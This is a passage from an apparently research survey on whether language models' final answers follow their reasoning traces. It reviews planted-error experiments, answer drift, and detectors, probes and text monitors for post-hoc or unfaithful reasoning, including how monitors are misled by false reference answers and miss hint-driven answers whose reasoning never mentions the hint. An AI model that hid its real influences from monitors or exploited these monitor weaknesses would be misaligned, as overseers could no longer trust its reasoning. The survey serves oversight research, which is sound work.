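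This happened 94 times with one version and 93 times with the other. A fixed set of rules then searched each unfinished trace for the last diagnosis the model had explicitly settled on, and found such a diagnosis in 75 traces from each version. The diagnosis the model gave when asked to finish matched this earlier one in 67 of the 75 traces for the first version and 58 for the second.

The matches and mismatches include quite different cases:

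- In one case, the model kept its diagnosis of vasa previa, a dangerous condition in which the baby's blood vessels lie across the cervix.
- In another, it replaced juvenile arthritis with osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, which the benchmark's grader accepted.
- In a third, the trace diagnosed heavy bleeding after birth with a clotting disorder, but the final answer mentioned only the bleeding. The grader had accepted the full diagnosis and rejected the shortened one.

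Someone who saw only the answer "osteosarcoma" would have no reason to suspect that the model had first diagnosed arthritis. The bleeding case shows that a response can also omit an important qualification while keeping the main conclusion. A mismatch between two diagnoses therefore doesn't always mean that the model revised its conclusion.

These figures come only from cases where the model failed to answer on its own, usually because it was still reasoning when it reached the limit. Its conclusions might carry over more or less often when it finishes normally.

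### When the response overturns the trace

In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) studied the opposite outcome in ten open models that answer questions about images. They wrote one false sentence at the start of each model's reasoning and let the model continue. For a photograph of a black cap, for example, they might write that the cap was red. The 3,000 questions covered photographs, charts and pictures of mathematics problems. For each model, they counted only the questions it answered correctly both without an inserted sentence and with a true one.

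On photographs, the models recovered and gave the right answer about half the time, and they gave the false answer 46 percent of the time. With a neutral sentence in the same position, 94 percent of the answers were correct, so the false content caused the drop in accuracy.

To see where the recoveries happened, Lyu and colleagues compared the answer stated in the trace with the answer in the response for 24,451 traces. Only 34.0 percent of the traces stated an explicit answer. In 2,914 of them, that answer was the false one, and in 742 of those, about a quarter, the response gave the right answer. Only 22 times did the trace state the right answer and the response give the false one.

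Two of the ten models, MiMo-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, produced 469 of the 742 reversals. ERNIE-4.5-VL committed to the false answer in 506 traces, and its final response reversed that answer in only 16 of them. How often a response reverses the answer in its trace therefore seems to depend heavily on the model.

Two-thirds of the traces stated no conclusion to compare with the response, which limits what anyone can learn from the comparison. Many of these traces still leaned towards an answer. In a sample of 3,000 traces labelled by other language models, about 14 percent of the right answers followed reasoning that had built on the false sentence.

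Most models also corrected the false sentence less often when it began with "Looking at the image", as if the model had already checked. On the mathematics problems, Qwen3.6-35B's recovery rate fell from 85 to 43 percent.

When the response did overturn the trace's conclusion, the model typically started the task again and answered from the image. A model that starts again may be less likely to reuse wording from the abandoned answer than one that edits what it has already written.

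### Does the model solve the problem again?

Phan and colleagues, whose planted sums produced the silent change from $20 to $18, tried to rule out this explanation. In their problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. With the planted sum in its trace, the model calculates that she has ten eggs left to sell. In the response, it adds three and four correctly and gets nine eggs left, without mentioning the earlier figure.

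The researchers repeated the experiment under several conditions. In one, they hid the question while the model wrote its response, so it had only the faulty trace to work from. In another, they made the response begin with "Based on my thinking above". The table shows how often a correct response followed a wrong trace on one set of school mathematics problems.

| Condition | Qwen3 4B | DeepSeek-R1 8B | DeepSeek-R1 14B | DeepSeek-R1 32B |
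|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 20% | 55% | 77% | 74% |
| Question hidden | 12% | 41% | 62% | 67% |
| Response begins "Based on my thinking above" | 12% | 32% | 55% | 63% |

The DeepSeek-R1 models here are distilled versions. They also recovered in about 70 percent of cases on newly written problems, so they can't simply have memorised the answers.

Phan and colleagues show that models can recover from a faulty trace without seeing the question. They conclude that the models don't just ignore the trace and solve the problem again, but hiding the question doesn't establish this. In their published example, the trace still contains all the numbers needed to redo the calculation (16 eggs, three for breakfast, four for muffins and $2 each), so the model could have done that. The experiment doesn't show whether the models noticed the error while reasoning or simply did the arithmetic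 correctly the second time.

The forced opening presents the answer as based on the thinking above, but the response then gives $18, although the thinking ended with $20. Like "As shown above" in the library memo, the phrase refers to support that isn't there, and a reader who can't see the trace can't tell. The experiment shows that a response can be presented as following from its trace while contradicting it. It doesn't show how often models write such false references on their own, because the researchers supplied the phrase.

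### Mismatches without planted errors

Planted errors make disagreements easy to study, but they don't show how common disagreements are in ordinary use. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) looked for disagreements in reasoning without planted errors. They gave six models questions about history, government and general facts in English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Ukrainian and Korean, and collected about 65,000 pieces of reasoning. They translated the non-English pieces into English, removed the final answer from every piece and asked another model which answer the remaining text supported. That model could also reply that the text was inconclusive.

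The share of cases in which the reasoning failed to support the model's answer ranged from 0.91 percent, for Qwen3-32B in English with thinking mode on, to 13.3 percent, for Qwen2.5-32B in Korean. All six models had their highest rates in Korean. These rates include inconclusive reasoning, so the paper overstates the highest one when it describes it as one response in eight contradicting its own answer.

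Mismatches between the reasoning and the answer were much more common when the answer was wrong. For Qwen2.5-32B in English, the rate was 12.9 percent for wrong answers and about 1.5 percent (calculated from the published figures) for right ones. A reader who finds that the reasoning doesn't support the answer therefore has good reason to check the answer, even without knowing how the mismatch arose.

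The rates are uncertain. Ovalle and colleagues compared the judge with human readers on only 24 examples, and the judge chose the same answer as the humans in 15. If it made random errors that often on ordinary reasoning, it would have reported far more mismatches than it did. So either the 24 examples were unusually hard, or the judge's errors tended to favour the answer the model gave. Translation may also have added errors, which makes the differences between languages harder to interpret.

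A mismatch can also have causes other than a changed conclusion. The model may never have had enough evidence for any answer, or it may have left out a step. Unsupported claims and ambiguous facts were the most common problems the study's judge flagged. A mismatch looks like a trace of a revised conclusion only when the reasoning clearly supports a different answer, and the published rates don't separate those cases from the inconclusive ones.

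### Answer drift

A model can also reach the right answer in its trace and then abandon it. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, call this *answer drift*. They search the trace for places where the model commits to an answer, such as "the answer is 12" or a result in a box, and list these answers in order as $\hat{a}_1, \ldots, \hat{a}_K$. If $a^*$ is the correct answer, the trace has drifted when

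$$\hat{a}_K \neq a^* \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{a}_i = a^* \text{ for some } i < K$$

A trace has drifted if its last answer is wrong but an earlier one was right. A trace that gives 12, then 15, then 12 again has not drifted if 12 is correct, even though the model changed its answer twice.

The definition covers only changes from a right answer to a wrong one. It leaves out two other kinds of revised conclusion: changes from a wrong answer to a right one, which Lee and colleagues treat as useful self-correction, and changes from one wrong answer to another. All three kinds leave an abandoned answer in the trace. The search finds only answers that the model states, so it will miss many changes if other models state answers as rarely as the image models did. Interrupting the model and asking for an answer, as Scalena and colleagues did, can reveal some of the unstated answers.

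One of the paper's examples doesn't quite fit the definition. In a competition problem whose answer is 279, a small Nemotron model works out 2304 − 2025 = 279, then writes "Is that correct?" and starts checking. It reaches 279 again, tries other approaches and runs out of tokens without giving a final answer. The last answer it mentions in the published excerpt is still 279, so the model failed to stop after finding the answer but doesn't seem to have switched to a different one. A user would see no answer, although the trace contained the right one several times.

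Developers have a good reason to train models out of this habit, and that training changes the traces. Lee and colleagues divided each trace at the points where the model stated an answer. During training, they rewarded the parts that led to a right answer and penalised the parts that led to a wrong one. Compared with a model trained by a similar method without this step, theirs used phrases such as "this approach is wrong" or "alternatively" 41 percent less often and phrases such as "that can't be right" 13 percent more often. Its average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems rose from 58.1 to 59.5 percent, and its responses stayed about the same length.

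Counts of visible changes of mind can't be carried over from one model to another, because a model that rarely announces a new approach may abandon fewer answers, or training may have changed only how it writes about abandoning them.

### Could the old framing reach the response?

The studies of planted errors compared answers, and did not measure whether a response that overturns its trace keeps the framing, tone or caveats of the abandoned answer. Their tasks also gave the models little opportunity to keep them, because a response about the colour of a cap or the price of some eggs needs hardly any framing, unlike a recommendation such as the one in the library memo.

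Either result is plausible. If the model starts the task again, it can frame its response from the first sentence to suit its new answer. Phan and colleagues' example responses look like this, setting out the correct calculation in order with no sign that the model had ever arrived at $20.

The trace is part of the input when the model writes its response, so the model could reuse phrases from the trace, as Matthew reused phrases from Mark. Loose descriptions are the most likely to survive, and the models in Kruthof's study often failed to update them. A response that adapted its trace in the same way might give the new recommendation and the right costs but still call the decision a question of independence.

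An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would collect traces in which the model settles on the server and traces in which it settles on the hosted service, then have the model write a response recommending the hosted service after each. Readers who didn't know which kind of trace came before a response would mark every sentence that seemed to fit the server better. If they marked about as many sentences in both groups, the old framing would not be reaching the response in a form readers can recognise. If they marked more in the responses that followed server traces, researchers could look at which kinds of wording carried over.

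### When outsiders see only a summary

All these comparisons need the raw trace. Anyone who runs an open model can read its trace, which is why nearly all the models in these studies are open. Young names DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and the OLMo-Think models as examples. Outsiders see at most a summary of Claude's reasoning, so they can't calculate how often its trace and response disagree.

An accurate summary can still hide a disagreement between the reasoning trace and the response. In the duck problem, the trace reached $20 and the response reached $18, but a summary in which the model works out how many eggs are left and multiplies by the price would fit both. If the summary included the $20, a reader would see that the answer had changed.

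Summaries also make it harder to tell where odd wording came from. Suppose a summary describes the library's decision as a question of independence, but the response recommends the hosted service. The reasoning may have favoured the server at first, or the summariser may have given too much weight to a point that was raised and rejected in the reasoning. A reader would need the raw trace to check which happened.

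Summaries of a model's reasoning can omit false starts, so a summary that shows none is weak evidence that the model went straight to its answer. Researchers could use open models to measure how often this happens, by having another model summarise traces that contain a known change of answer and counting how many summaries still mention the first answer.

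## How accurately can after-the-fact reasoning be recognised from the text alone?

Someone who can't look inside a model or rerun it with a different prompt has to judge its reasoning from the text alone. Psychologists have studied the same problem in people by getting participants to give reasons for choices they had never made, then checking whether those reasons read differently from reasons for real choices.

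### Explaining a choice one never made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick with a hidden second card to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

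Participants spotted the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 percent. That rose to no more than 26 percent when counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. The swap was no easier to catch when the two faces were very different. Hall's group later repeated the trick with jam and tea in *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), where participants detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

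The participants who missed a swap explained why they had preferred the face in their hand. Three raters, who didn't know which trials involved a swap, compared these explanations with the ones people gave for their real choices. The two sets were about equally detailed, emotional and certain, and they matched in length, tense and amount of laughter. The only difference the raters found was that people commented on their own choice more often after a swap, typically by questioning their motives, but they did so in only 5 percent of the reports. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) then compared the wording, using word counts and a statistical analysis of meaning, and found very few differences.

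Some of the 2005 explanations contained a leftover from the original choice. One participant said "I chose her because she smiled" about a woman with a solemn face, and must have been describing the woman they originally picked. Other participants named a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. They must have invented that reason, but it fits the substituted photograph. As with the steered models that argued about limes and Lionel Messi, the leftover comes from the reasoning that matched the original answer, and the invented reason leaves none. A reader would also need the photograph to know that the woman wasn't smiling.

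All the participants gave their reasons after choosing, whether or not the experimenter had swapped the photographs. The experiment therefore shows that reasons for a choice someone didn't make can pass for reasons for one they did, but not that the ordinary reasons were wrong. *A first person access*, a later paper on the same research, reports that the team concluded people are unaware of how they choose even when nobody tricks them. The 2005 paper offers this only as a "radical reading" of its results.

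### Eleven detectors

Language models produce far more text than any psychology experiment, so researchers have tried to automate the reading. Shen and colleagues, whose annotators compiled the eight signs of unfaithful reasoning, ran eleven detection methods on their annotated traces. Two were baselines (random guessing and a measure of the text's fluency). Five altered the trace or the question and checked whether the answer changed, and two used the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. The last two used another language model to judge the reasoning, either step by step or as a whole.

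The judge that read the whole trace did best in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and subject. Its F1 scores ranged from 41.6 to 79.2 out of 100. F1 combines the share of flagged traces that annotators judged unfaithful with the share of unfaithful traces that the method caught.

The judge's F1 score was lower on traces from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash than on those from two smaller open models. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models write more deceptive explanations, but F1 also falls when unfaithful traces are rare. On algebra problems, the judge scored 67.8 on Llama 3.1's traces and 41.6 on Gemini's, while random guessing scored 37.4 and 13.6. Much of the gap between the judge's two scores may therefore come from how common unfaithful traces are in each set, rather than from more deceptive explanations.

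### Right answers and wrong answers

In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) reanalysed a newer release of the same data, with 1,303 usable traces. They measured the detectors by AUROC, which depends much less on how common unfaithful traces are, and separated right answers from wrong ones. The annotators had labelled 45 percent of the wrong-answer traces unfaithful, but only 14 percent of the right-answer traces. Flagging every wrong answer, without reading any reasoning, would therefore score an AUROC of about 0.70, higher than any of the simple metrics scored.

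Only a language model acting as a judge did better. Angdembay and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the question, the options and the full response, but not the correct answer, and asked it for an unfaithfulness score from 0 to 100. Its overall AUROC was 0.782, and the table gives the breakdown. The judge scored every labelled trace, while the other figures come from 633 traces by the two open models.

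| Method | What it uses | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | A reading of the whole response | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Step removal (reversed) | How far the answer's probability moves when a step is missing | 0.667 | 0.530 |
| Prefix instability (reversed) | How far the answer probabilities shift from one step to the next | 0.659 | 0.481 |
| Unsupported steps | How many steps don't follow from the text before them | 0.626 | 0.541 |
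| Length | The number of steps | 0.622 | 0.547 |

"Reversed" means that a high value counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning, although by the metric's rationale it should be a sign of faithful reasoning.

The simple metrics were moderately useful on right answers. None was detectably better than guessing on wrong answers, though the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect. Trace length explains part of the success on right answers, because longer traces contain more steps and therefore more unsupported ones. When Angdembay and colleagues divided by length, the count of unsupported steps lost its signal, while step removal and prefix instability kept nearly all of theirs.

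The judge also did much worse on wrong answers, where it had to tell an honest mistake from an unfaithful one. It scored 0.679 on these overall, but part of that comes from differences between the four models, since it scored only 0.60 to 0.66 within any single model's wrong answers. Its score on wrong answers also varied by subject, from 0.880 on algebra to 0.604 on questions about common misconceptions. An algebra solution probably gives a reader more to check, since each line has to follow from the one before.

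### Why step removal points the wrong way

The step-removal metric tests how much an answer depends on the written reasoning. For a trace with $T$ steps that ends in the answer $a^*$, it deletes each step in turn, measures how far the probability of $a^*$ moves, and averages the results:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left|P(a^*\mid \text{trace}) - P(a^*\mid \text{trace without step } i)\right|$$

The metric is based on the idea that if deleting steps affects the answer, the answer depended on those steps, so a high score should indicate faithful reasoning. Among correct answers, however, traces that the annotators considered faithful averaged 0.230, while those they considered post-hoc averaged 0.405. Used as intended, the metric had an AUROC of 0.333 on correct answers, which is worse than chance (0.5).

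Angdembay and colleagues suggest this is because a model that can solve a problem can also fill in a missing step. In the problem about the woman who sells her ducks' eggs, deleting the line that says she uses seven eggs does little harm, because the model can add three and four again. If a model could not have solved the problem and has written an argument for an answer it got from somewhere else, it has only the text to support that answer, so deleting a step does more damage.

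To test their explanation, Angdembay and colleagues took maths problems that two small models had got wrong and asked them again with the hint "I think the answer is" followed by the correct answer. They kept the traces in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. Step removal again did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.251 for Qwen 2.5 7B. But the faithful traces came from problems the models had already solved unaided, so one would expect those answers to survive a missing step. The researchers accept that the test illustrates their explanation more than it independently confirms it.

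It is also unclear whether the metric or the annotators' labels described the model more accurately. If a model reaches the same answer with a step removed, it may never have needed that step, and Cox and colleagues would count this as a sign that the answer was already fixed. An annotator who sees a clean derivation cannot know this and labels the derivation faithful. Both could be right, since post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. Step removal measures whether the answer depends on the text, while the annotators judged whether the text looked like genuine reasoning. Text can pass either test and fail the other, and the reversed scores are a good reason not to use one as a check on the other.

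### Rationalisations written to order

An easy way to get reasoning that is certainly post-hoc is to ask for it. Angdembay and colleagues gave seven open models a set of maths problems. They sometimes asked the model to solve the problem, and at other times gave it the correct answer and asked for "clear, convincing step-by-step reasoning" that led there, so they knew which texts were post-hoc. Of the genuine solutions, they kept only those that reached the correct answer, so both kinds of text end the same way.

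The two kinds of text look very similar. Simple features of style separated them with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.67, near chance for five of the seven models. A classifier trained on the wording reached 0.50 on Llama's texts and 0.56 on Qwen's. Both methods are weak, and Angdembay and colleagues used the GPT-4o-mini judge only on the human-annotated traces, so a better method might find differences that these missed. Still, this is the most direct evidence on what wording alone reveals when the experimenters know how every text was produced, and it is much less encouraging than the judge's 0.830.

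Probes distinguished the texts better, with an AUROC of up to 0.81. But the probes trained on these rationalisations, which were produced on request, failed on human-annotated traces. For Llama, their average AUROC was 0.431 on wrong answers, which is below chance, and 0.557 on right answers, not distinguishable from chance.

Nobody has established why. One plausible reason is that a model asked to write a convincing justification is doing an ordinary writing task, with the answer and the purpose stated in the prompt. A probe may learn to recognise that task, which is missing when a model rationalises unprompted. The direction that best separated the made-to-order texts from genuine solutions pointed slightly away from the direction that separated the annotated traces, which fits this explanation to some extent.

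Training on hinted traces worked somewhat better. For Llama, a probe trained on maths problems where a hint had changed the answer reached an average AUROC of 0.616 on the annotated wrong answers, a small effect but unlikely to be chance. For Qwen, training on the maths problems didn't help, but training on hinted logic questions helped a little. The logic questions didn't help for Llama. Oddly, the hinted traces all end in right answers, yet what the Llama probe learned from them carried over only to wrong ones. A detector's score on one kind of rationalisation is therefore a poor guide to its score on another, and the kind that is easiest to produce seems to be the least useful for training.

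### Text monitors against probes

Mirtaheri and Belkin compared a text monitor with probes on the same hint tests. The task was to distinguish "motivated" answers from "aligned" ones, which the model would have given without the hint. The researchers gave the monitor, GPT-5-nano, the hinted question, the full trace, the answer and an explanation of how they had inserted the hint.

Probes at the end of the trace beat the monitor on all three models, clearly for Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B and narrowly for Llama 3.1 8B. Probes that read the activations before the model had written anything did about as well as the monitor with the whole trace. In one example, Qwen answered A to the plain question and B when a tag in the prompt marked B as correct. In its reasoning, it argued for B and never mentioned the tag. The monitor did not flag the trace, while the probe scored it 0.954 for having followed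 the hint.

The comparison favours the probes, which were trained on thousands of labelled examples of this kind, while the monitor is a small, cheap model that was given only instructions. Training a text classifier on the same examples would be fairer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison for reasoning about software security, and the text classifiers matched the probes. But the task was to detect whether a trace contained a certain step, such as following data through a program, and a text classifier should be able to find a step that is written in the trace.

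Their study also shows how easily a monitor's score can overstate its ability to interpret reasoning. In a small hint test, their monitor correctly separated changed answers from unchanged ones, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning trace may have contributed nothing. Any test of a text monitor should include such a rule for comparison. In the security study, a jury of three language models had the code, the trace, the final answer and the correct answer, yet graded DeepSeek-14B's analyses less accurately than a rule that called every one correct. A monitor can therefore fail because it interprets the text poorly, even when the text contains the information it needs.

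Monitors and probes may also detect different things. On 144 wrong answers from Llama, Angdembay and colleagues found almost no correlation between the judge's scores and a probe's. The judge had an AUROC of 0.599, the probe 0.656 and a simple average of their scores 0.699. The probe apparently picked up information that this judge didn't get from the text, though this is one small sample from one model.

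### Giving the monitor a verdict

A monitor's assessment of a trace also depends on its assessment of the answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 difficult physics questions. They asked eight monitors to decide whether each solution contained an error and to name the first false step. This tests error detection rather than recognition of post-hoc reasoning, but both require judging an argument separately from its conclusion.

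Without a reference answer, the monitors' balanced accuracy averaged 0.637. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed, so guessing gives 0.5. When Yeadon and colleagues supplied the correct answer, the average rose to 0.796. Nearly all the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with a wrong final answer, which a monitor can flag without following the argument. Of the 24 solutions that contained an error but still reached the right answer, the monitors caught no more than before, and possibly fewer.

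Yeadon and colleagues then showed seven of the monitors solutions with wrong conclusions that they had already assessed, and presented each conclusion as the certified correct answer. The share of solutions that the monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. In 98 of the 177 cases where a monitor had previously located the first error exactly, it now passed the solution as free of errors.

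The researchers also misled the monitors in the opposite direction, by presenting a wrong answer as correct so that sound solutions appeared to have the wrong conclusion. The monitors then flagged 58 percentage points more of the sound solutions. In 83 percent of the newly flagged cases, the monitor placed the error in the middle of the argument rather than in the conclusion. The reasoning contained no such error, and the monitor apparently reported one because the false answer implied that there was one. This closely resembles the post-hoc reasoning that monitors are supposed to catch, though the experiment doesn't show how the monitors arrived at these faults.

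More accurate monitors were not harder to mislead. Fable 5, a recent Anthropic model, was the most accurate of the eight monitors without a reference answer, at 0.844. It flagged 83 percent of the solutions with wrong conclusions when it had no reference answer, but 19 percent when the researchers falsely told it the conclusions were correct.

Anyone looking for traces of a revised conclusion runs the same risk, as Supreme Court watchers did after hearing the rumours about Roberts. Shen and colleagues' annotators may have been affected too. Angdembay and colleagues think it plausible that the annotators could see whether each answer was correct, which would help explain why so many of the unfaithful labels fall on wrong answers.

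### Planted plot holes

The monitors in these studies were looking for errors or hidden influences, not for text left over from another version. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) comes closer to that by testing whether language models can spot plot holes. To create a plot hole, the researchers picked a fact established in the opening of a human-written story, had a model rewrite the story as if that fact were false, and joined the original opening to the later part of the rewrite. Much like the library memo, the finished story combines parts of two versions.

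The language models of the time struggled to tell the flawed stories from intact ones, even with more reasoning effort, and they did worse as the stories got longer. Newer models would probably do better. In the same study, stories that language models had summarised or written triggered more plot-hole detections than the human originals. This fits the evidence that models often miss the consequences of a change when they rewrite a document.

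A major advantage of this design is that the experimenters know which texts contain a planted change without relying on readers' judgements. But a plot hole is a contradiction between facts, while most of the misfits in the library memo concern emphasis and tone, and are probably harder to spot. The same method could produce suitable test texts, for example by joining the opening of a memo favouring the server to the ending of one favouring the hosted service. Even then, catching every planted join would show only that a reader can recognise a revision, not that they can recognise post-hoc reasoning.

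### Labels that come from reading

Shen and colleagues used "observable signals of unfaithfulness" as substitutes for the models' internal reasoning because their annotators saw only the text. A detector's agreement with those labels therefore measures how closely it matches the judgments of two people who read the same text.

Using these labels to show that visible signs reveal hidden reasoning is therefore circular. Suppose that explaining the chosen option at length and skimming over the others were only a stylistic habit, unrelated to when the model settled on its answer. The annotators would still mark such traces as post-hoc, the judge would still pick them out, and the AUROC would be just as high. The judge's AUROC of 0.830 on right answers therefore measures only how well GPT-4o-mini reproduces the opinions of two experts. The prompt that Shen and colleagues published for language-model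 judges also describes some of the signs the annotators used, such as a sudden, unexplained change of conclusion.

The labels are also less settled than the annotators' close agreement suggests. Shen and colleagues count 185 traces with a right answer and unfaithful reasoning in their paper, but the release that Angdembay and colleagues analysed has only 107, although it contains more traces overall. In the paper, 52 percent of unfaithful traces end in a wrong answer, compared with 69 percent in the release. The documentation also mixed up the codes for right and wrong answers until the maintainers corrected it in July 2026.

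Hint tests avoid this circularity because their labels come from comparing two answers, so nobody has to judge whether the reasoning looks suspicious. Researchers check the traces only to remove those that mention the hint, usually with a keyword search.

A hint-test label shows only that the answer changed, not when the model settled on it. Angdembay and colleagues therefore treat it as an inference that the model started from the answer.

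Chance can also change a model's answer. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different attempts. Angdembay and colleagues retested Llama, without the hint, on the problems it had apparently solved because of one. It solved 59 percent of them on a single new attempt, so many of the answers attributed to the hint might have come up anyway. Only 47 of the 185 problems remained unsolved after two further attempts. Mirtaheri and Belkin largely avoided this problem by making their models always choose the most probable token.

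Hint tests have another drawback for studying remnants of earlier conclusions. The model receives the hint before it starts writing, so the trace need not contain any earlier conclusion. In one of Angdembay and colleagues' examples, Llama answered E without a hint. With a hint towards B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B, and nothing in the wording suggested that it had ever been likely to answer E.

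A Llama probe trained on hinted traces did better than chance on the annotated ones, which is the best evidence that the human labels capture more than style. A text classifier trained on the same hinted traces did not (AUROC 0.476), so the probe seems to have used something other than obvious features of the wording. However, Angdembay and colleagues recorded the activations while the model reread its finished trace, so the probe may have detected qualities of the text that the simple classifier missed. Li, Ma and colleagues raise this problem about their own probes, which did no better on a model's own reasoning than on another model's.

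Visible signs can also become more common for reasons unrelated to how a model reaches its answer. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) describes a very small pilot in which a model was told that someone would inspect its reasoning and was asked to write about evaluators and strategy. A score based mainly on suspicious phrases rose by about 5 points out of 100 on average, as expected given the request. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with ones from a prompt that contained no reasoning. For four of the eight questions, this affected the answer's probability no more than the same change did elsewhere in the prompt. The model had only half a billion parameters, so the result suggests that scores of this kind can mislead but doesn't show how often they do.

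Most of the other models in these studies are small or old as well. The annotated traces come from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge is a July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The physics study is the main exception. Without a reference answer, its weakest monitor scored 0.525 and its strongest 0.844, which suggests that a current model would judge the annotated traces more accurately than GPT-4o-mini did. But current models would write different traces. They may produce more post-hoc reasoning on easy questions, as Boppana and colleagues' results for larger models suggest, and they may write it more smoothly. Nobody has yet measured whether monitors have improved faster than post-hoc reasoning has become harder to recognise.

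## Does removing the visible traces remove the dependence on the answer?

Angdembay and colleagues gave models an answer and asked for the steps that led to it, so the reasoning was certainly post-hoc. Developers do the same on a much larger scale to produce training data, and some tell the model to write as though it had never seen the answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this instruction makes the reasoning less dependent on the answer or only makes the dependence harder to see.

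The study's traces contain no leftovers in the strict sense, because the model saw only one answer and never had to abandon it. The visible signs are words copied from the answer and remarks showing that the model already had it. One trace includes a plan to "Identify Key Themes from the Provided Response" and then a remark that the model's thinking "aligns perfectly with the structure and content of the assistant's provided response". The study therefore can't show whether a leftover indicates a revision, but it is relevant to whether clean wording is evidence against post-hoc reasoning.

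### Why developers work backwards

Training a model to reason requires examples of good reasoning, which are much scarcer than good answers. In mathematics, a model can attempt a problem many times and a program can pick out the successful attempts, but no program can check a short story this way. Wang, Que and colleagues (2025) therefore started from finished texts, including stories from online writing communities, and searched for a train of thought that could have led to each one (*Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*). A model drafted a plan and rewrote it piece by piece, and the search kept whichever version made the finished text most predictable. This produced 20,000 traces.

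The prompts also encouraged phrases such as "Hmm...maybe I can..." and "Wait, that's a bit..." to make the reasoning sound more human. The finished text stayed the same while the reasoning was generated, so a "wait" in one of these traces can suggest a change of mind that never happened. A model trained on these traces may learn to write such phrases without revising anything, which is another reason to distrust stated revisions.

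Hard problems give developers a different reason to work backwards from the answer. A model trained by trial and error learns nothing useful from a problem until it has solved it at least once. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) avoided this by giving a teacher model both the problem and the solution, and training it to write explanations for a student model.

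But the student will have to reason without the answer. If an explanation includes steps that make sense only to someone who already knows the answer, the student learns a way of reasoning it can't use. Peng and colleagues found that training Qwen3-8B on ordinary backward reasoning cut its score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 70.0 to 33.3 percent. Some of that loss may have occurred because the training questions included little mathematics of that kind.

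### Three measures of dependence

Peng and colleagues call the answer's influence on a reasoning trace *anchoring* and measure it in three ways. In the formulas below, $Q$ is the question, $A$ is the answer and $R$ is the trace.

*Lexical anchoring* measures how much of the answer's wording appears in the trace:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R, A)}{|A|}$$

LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps, and $|A|$ is the length of the answer. The final version of the measure also filters out wording that comes from the question.

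In an invented example, the question is "Should the library run its own server or pay for a hosted service?" and the answer is "Pay for a hosted service because staff time is scarce." Removing the question's words from the answer leaves five words, "because staff time is scarce". One trace is "The technician is busy, so staff time is the limit." It shares "staff time is" with the answer, so it scores 3/5, or 0.6. Another trace, "The technician has few free hours, which settles the matter," contains the same argument but scores 0.

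*Trajectory anchoring* measures how much seeing the answer reduces a model's uncertainty about each next token of the trace. The standard measure of this uncertainty is entropy, written $H$. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a trace has reached "The main problem is". Without the answer, the model gives "cost" and "time" equal chances, which is an entropy of 1 bit. With the answer in view, it gives "time" 90 percent, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. The gap at that token is 0.53 bits, and the measure averages such gaps over the trace:

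$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_t \Big[H(\text{next token}\mid Q, R_{<t}) - H(\text{next token}\mid Q, A, R_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $R_{<t}$ is the trace up to that point. To save computing time, Peng and colleagues checked only five points in each trace, from 10 to 90 percent of the way through.

*Probabilistic anchoring* runs in the other direction and measures how far the trace gives the answer away. Let $s$ be the average number of bits of surprise per token when a model reads the answer:

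$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{prob}} = \frac{s(A\mid Q) - s(A\mid Q,R)}{s(A\mid Q)}$$

If the answer has 2 bits of surprise per token given the question alone and 1.5 given the question and the trace, the trace removes a quarter of the surprise and scores 0.25. Negative scores count as zero.

### What happens when the model has to hide the answer

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter model, and questions that people had asked chatbots on the comparison site LMArena. A neutral prompt asked for an explanation of the given answer. A second prompt added an order, repeated three times, not to state or hint at the answer in the explanation. A harsher version forbade "ANY discernible signs that you have peeked at the Solution" and threatened punishment by "the Almighty Ruler". The table also includes Peng and colleagues' own method, in which the model first writes an outline.

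| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the answer, with threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
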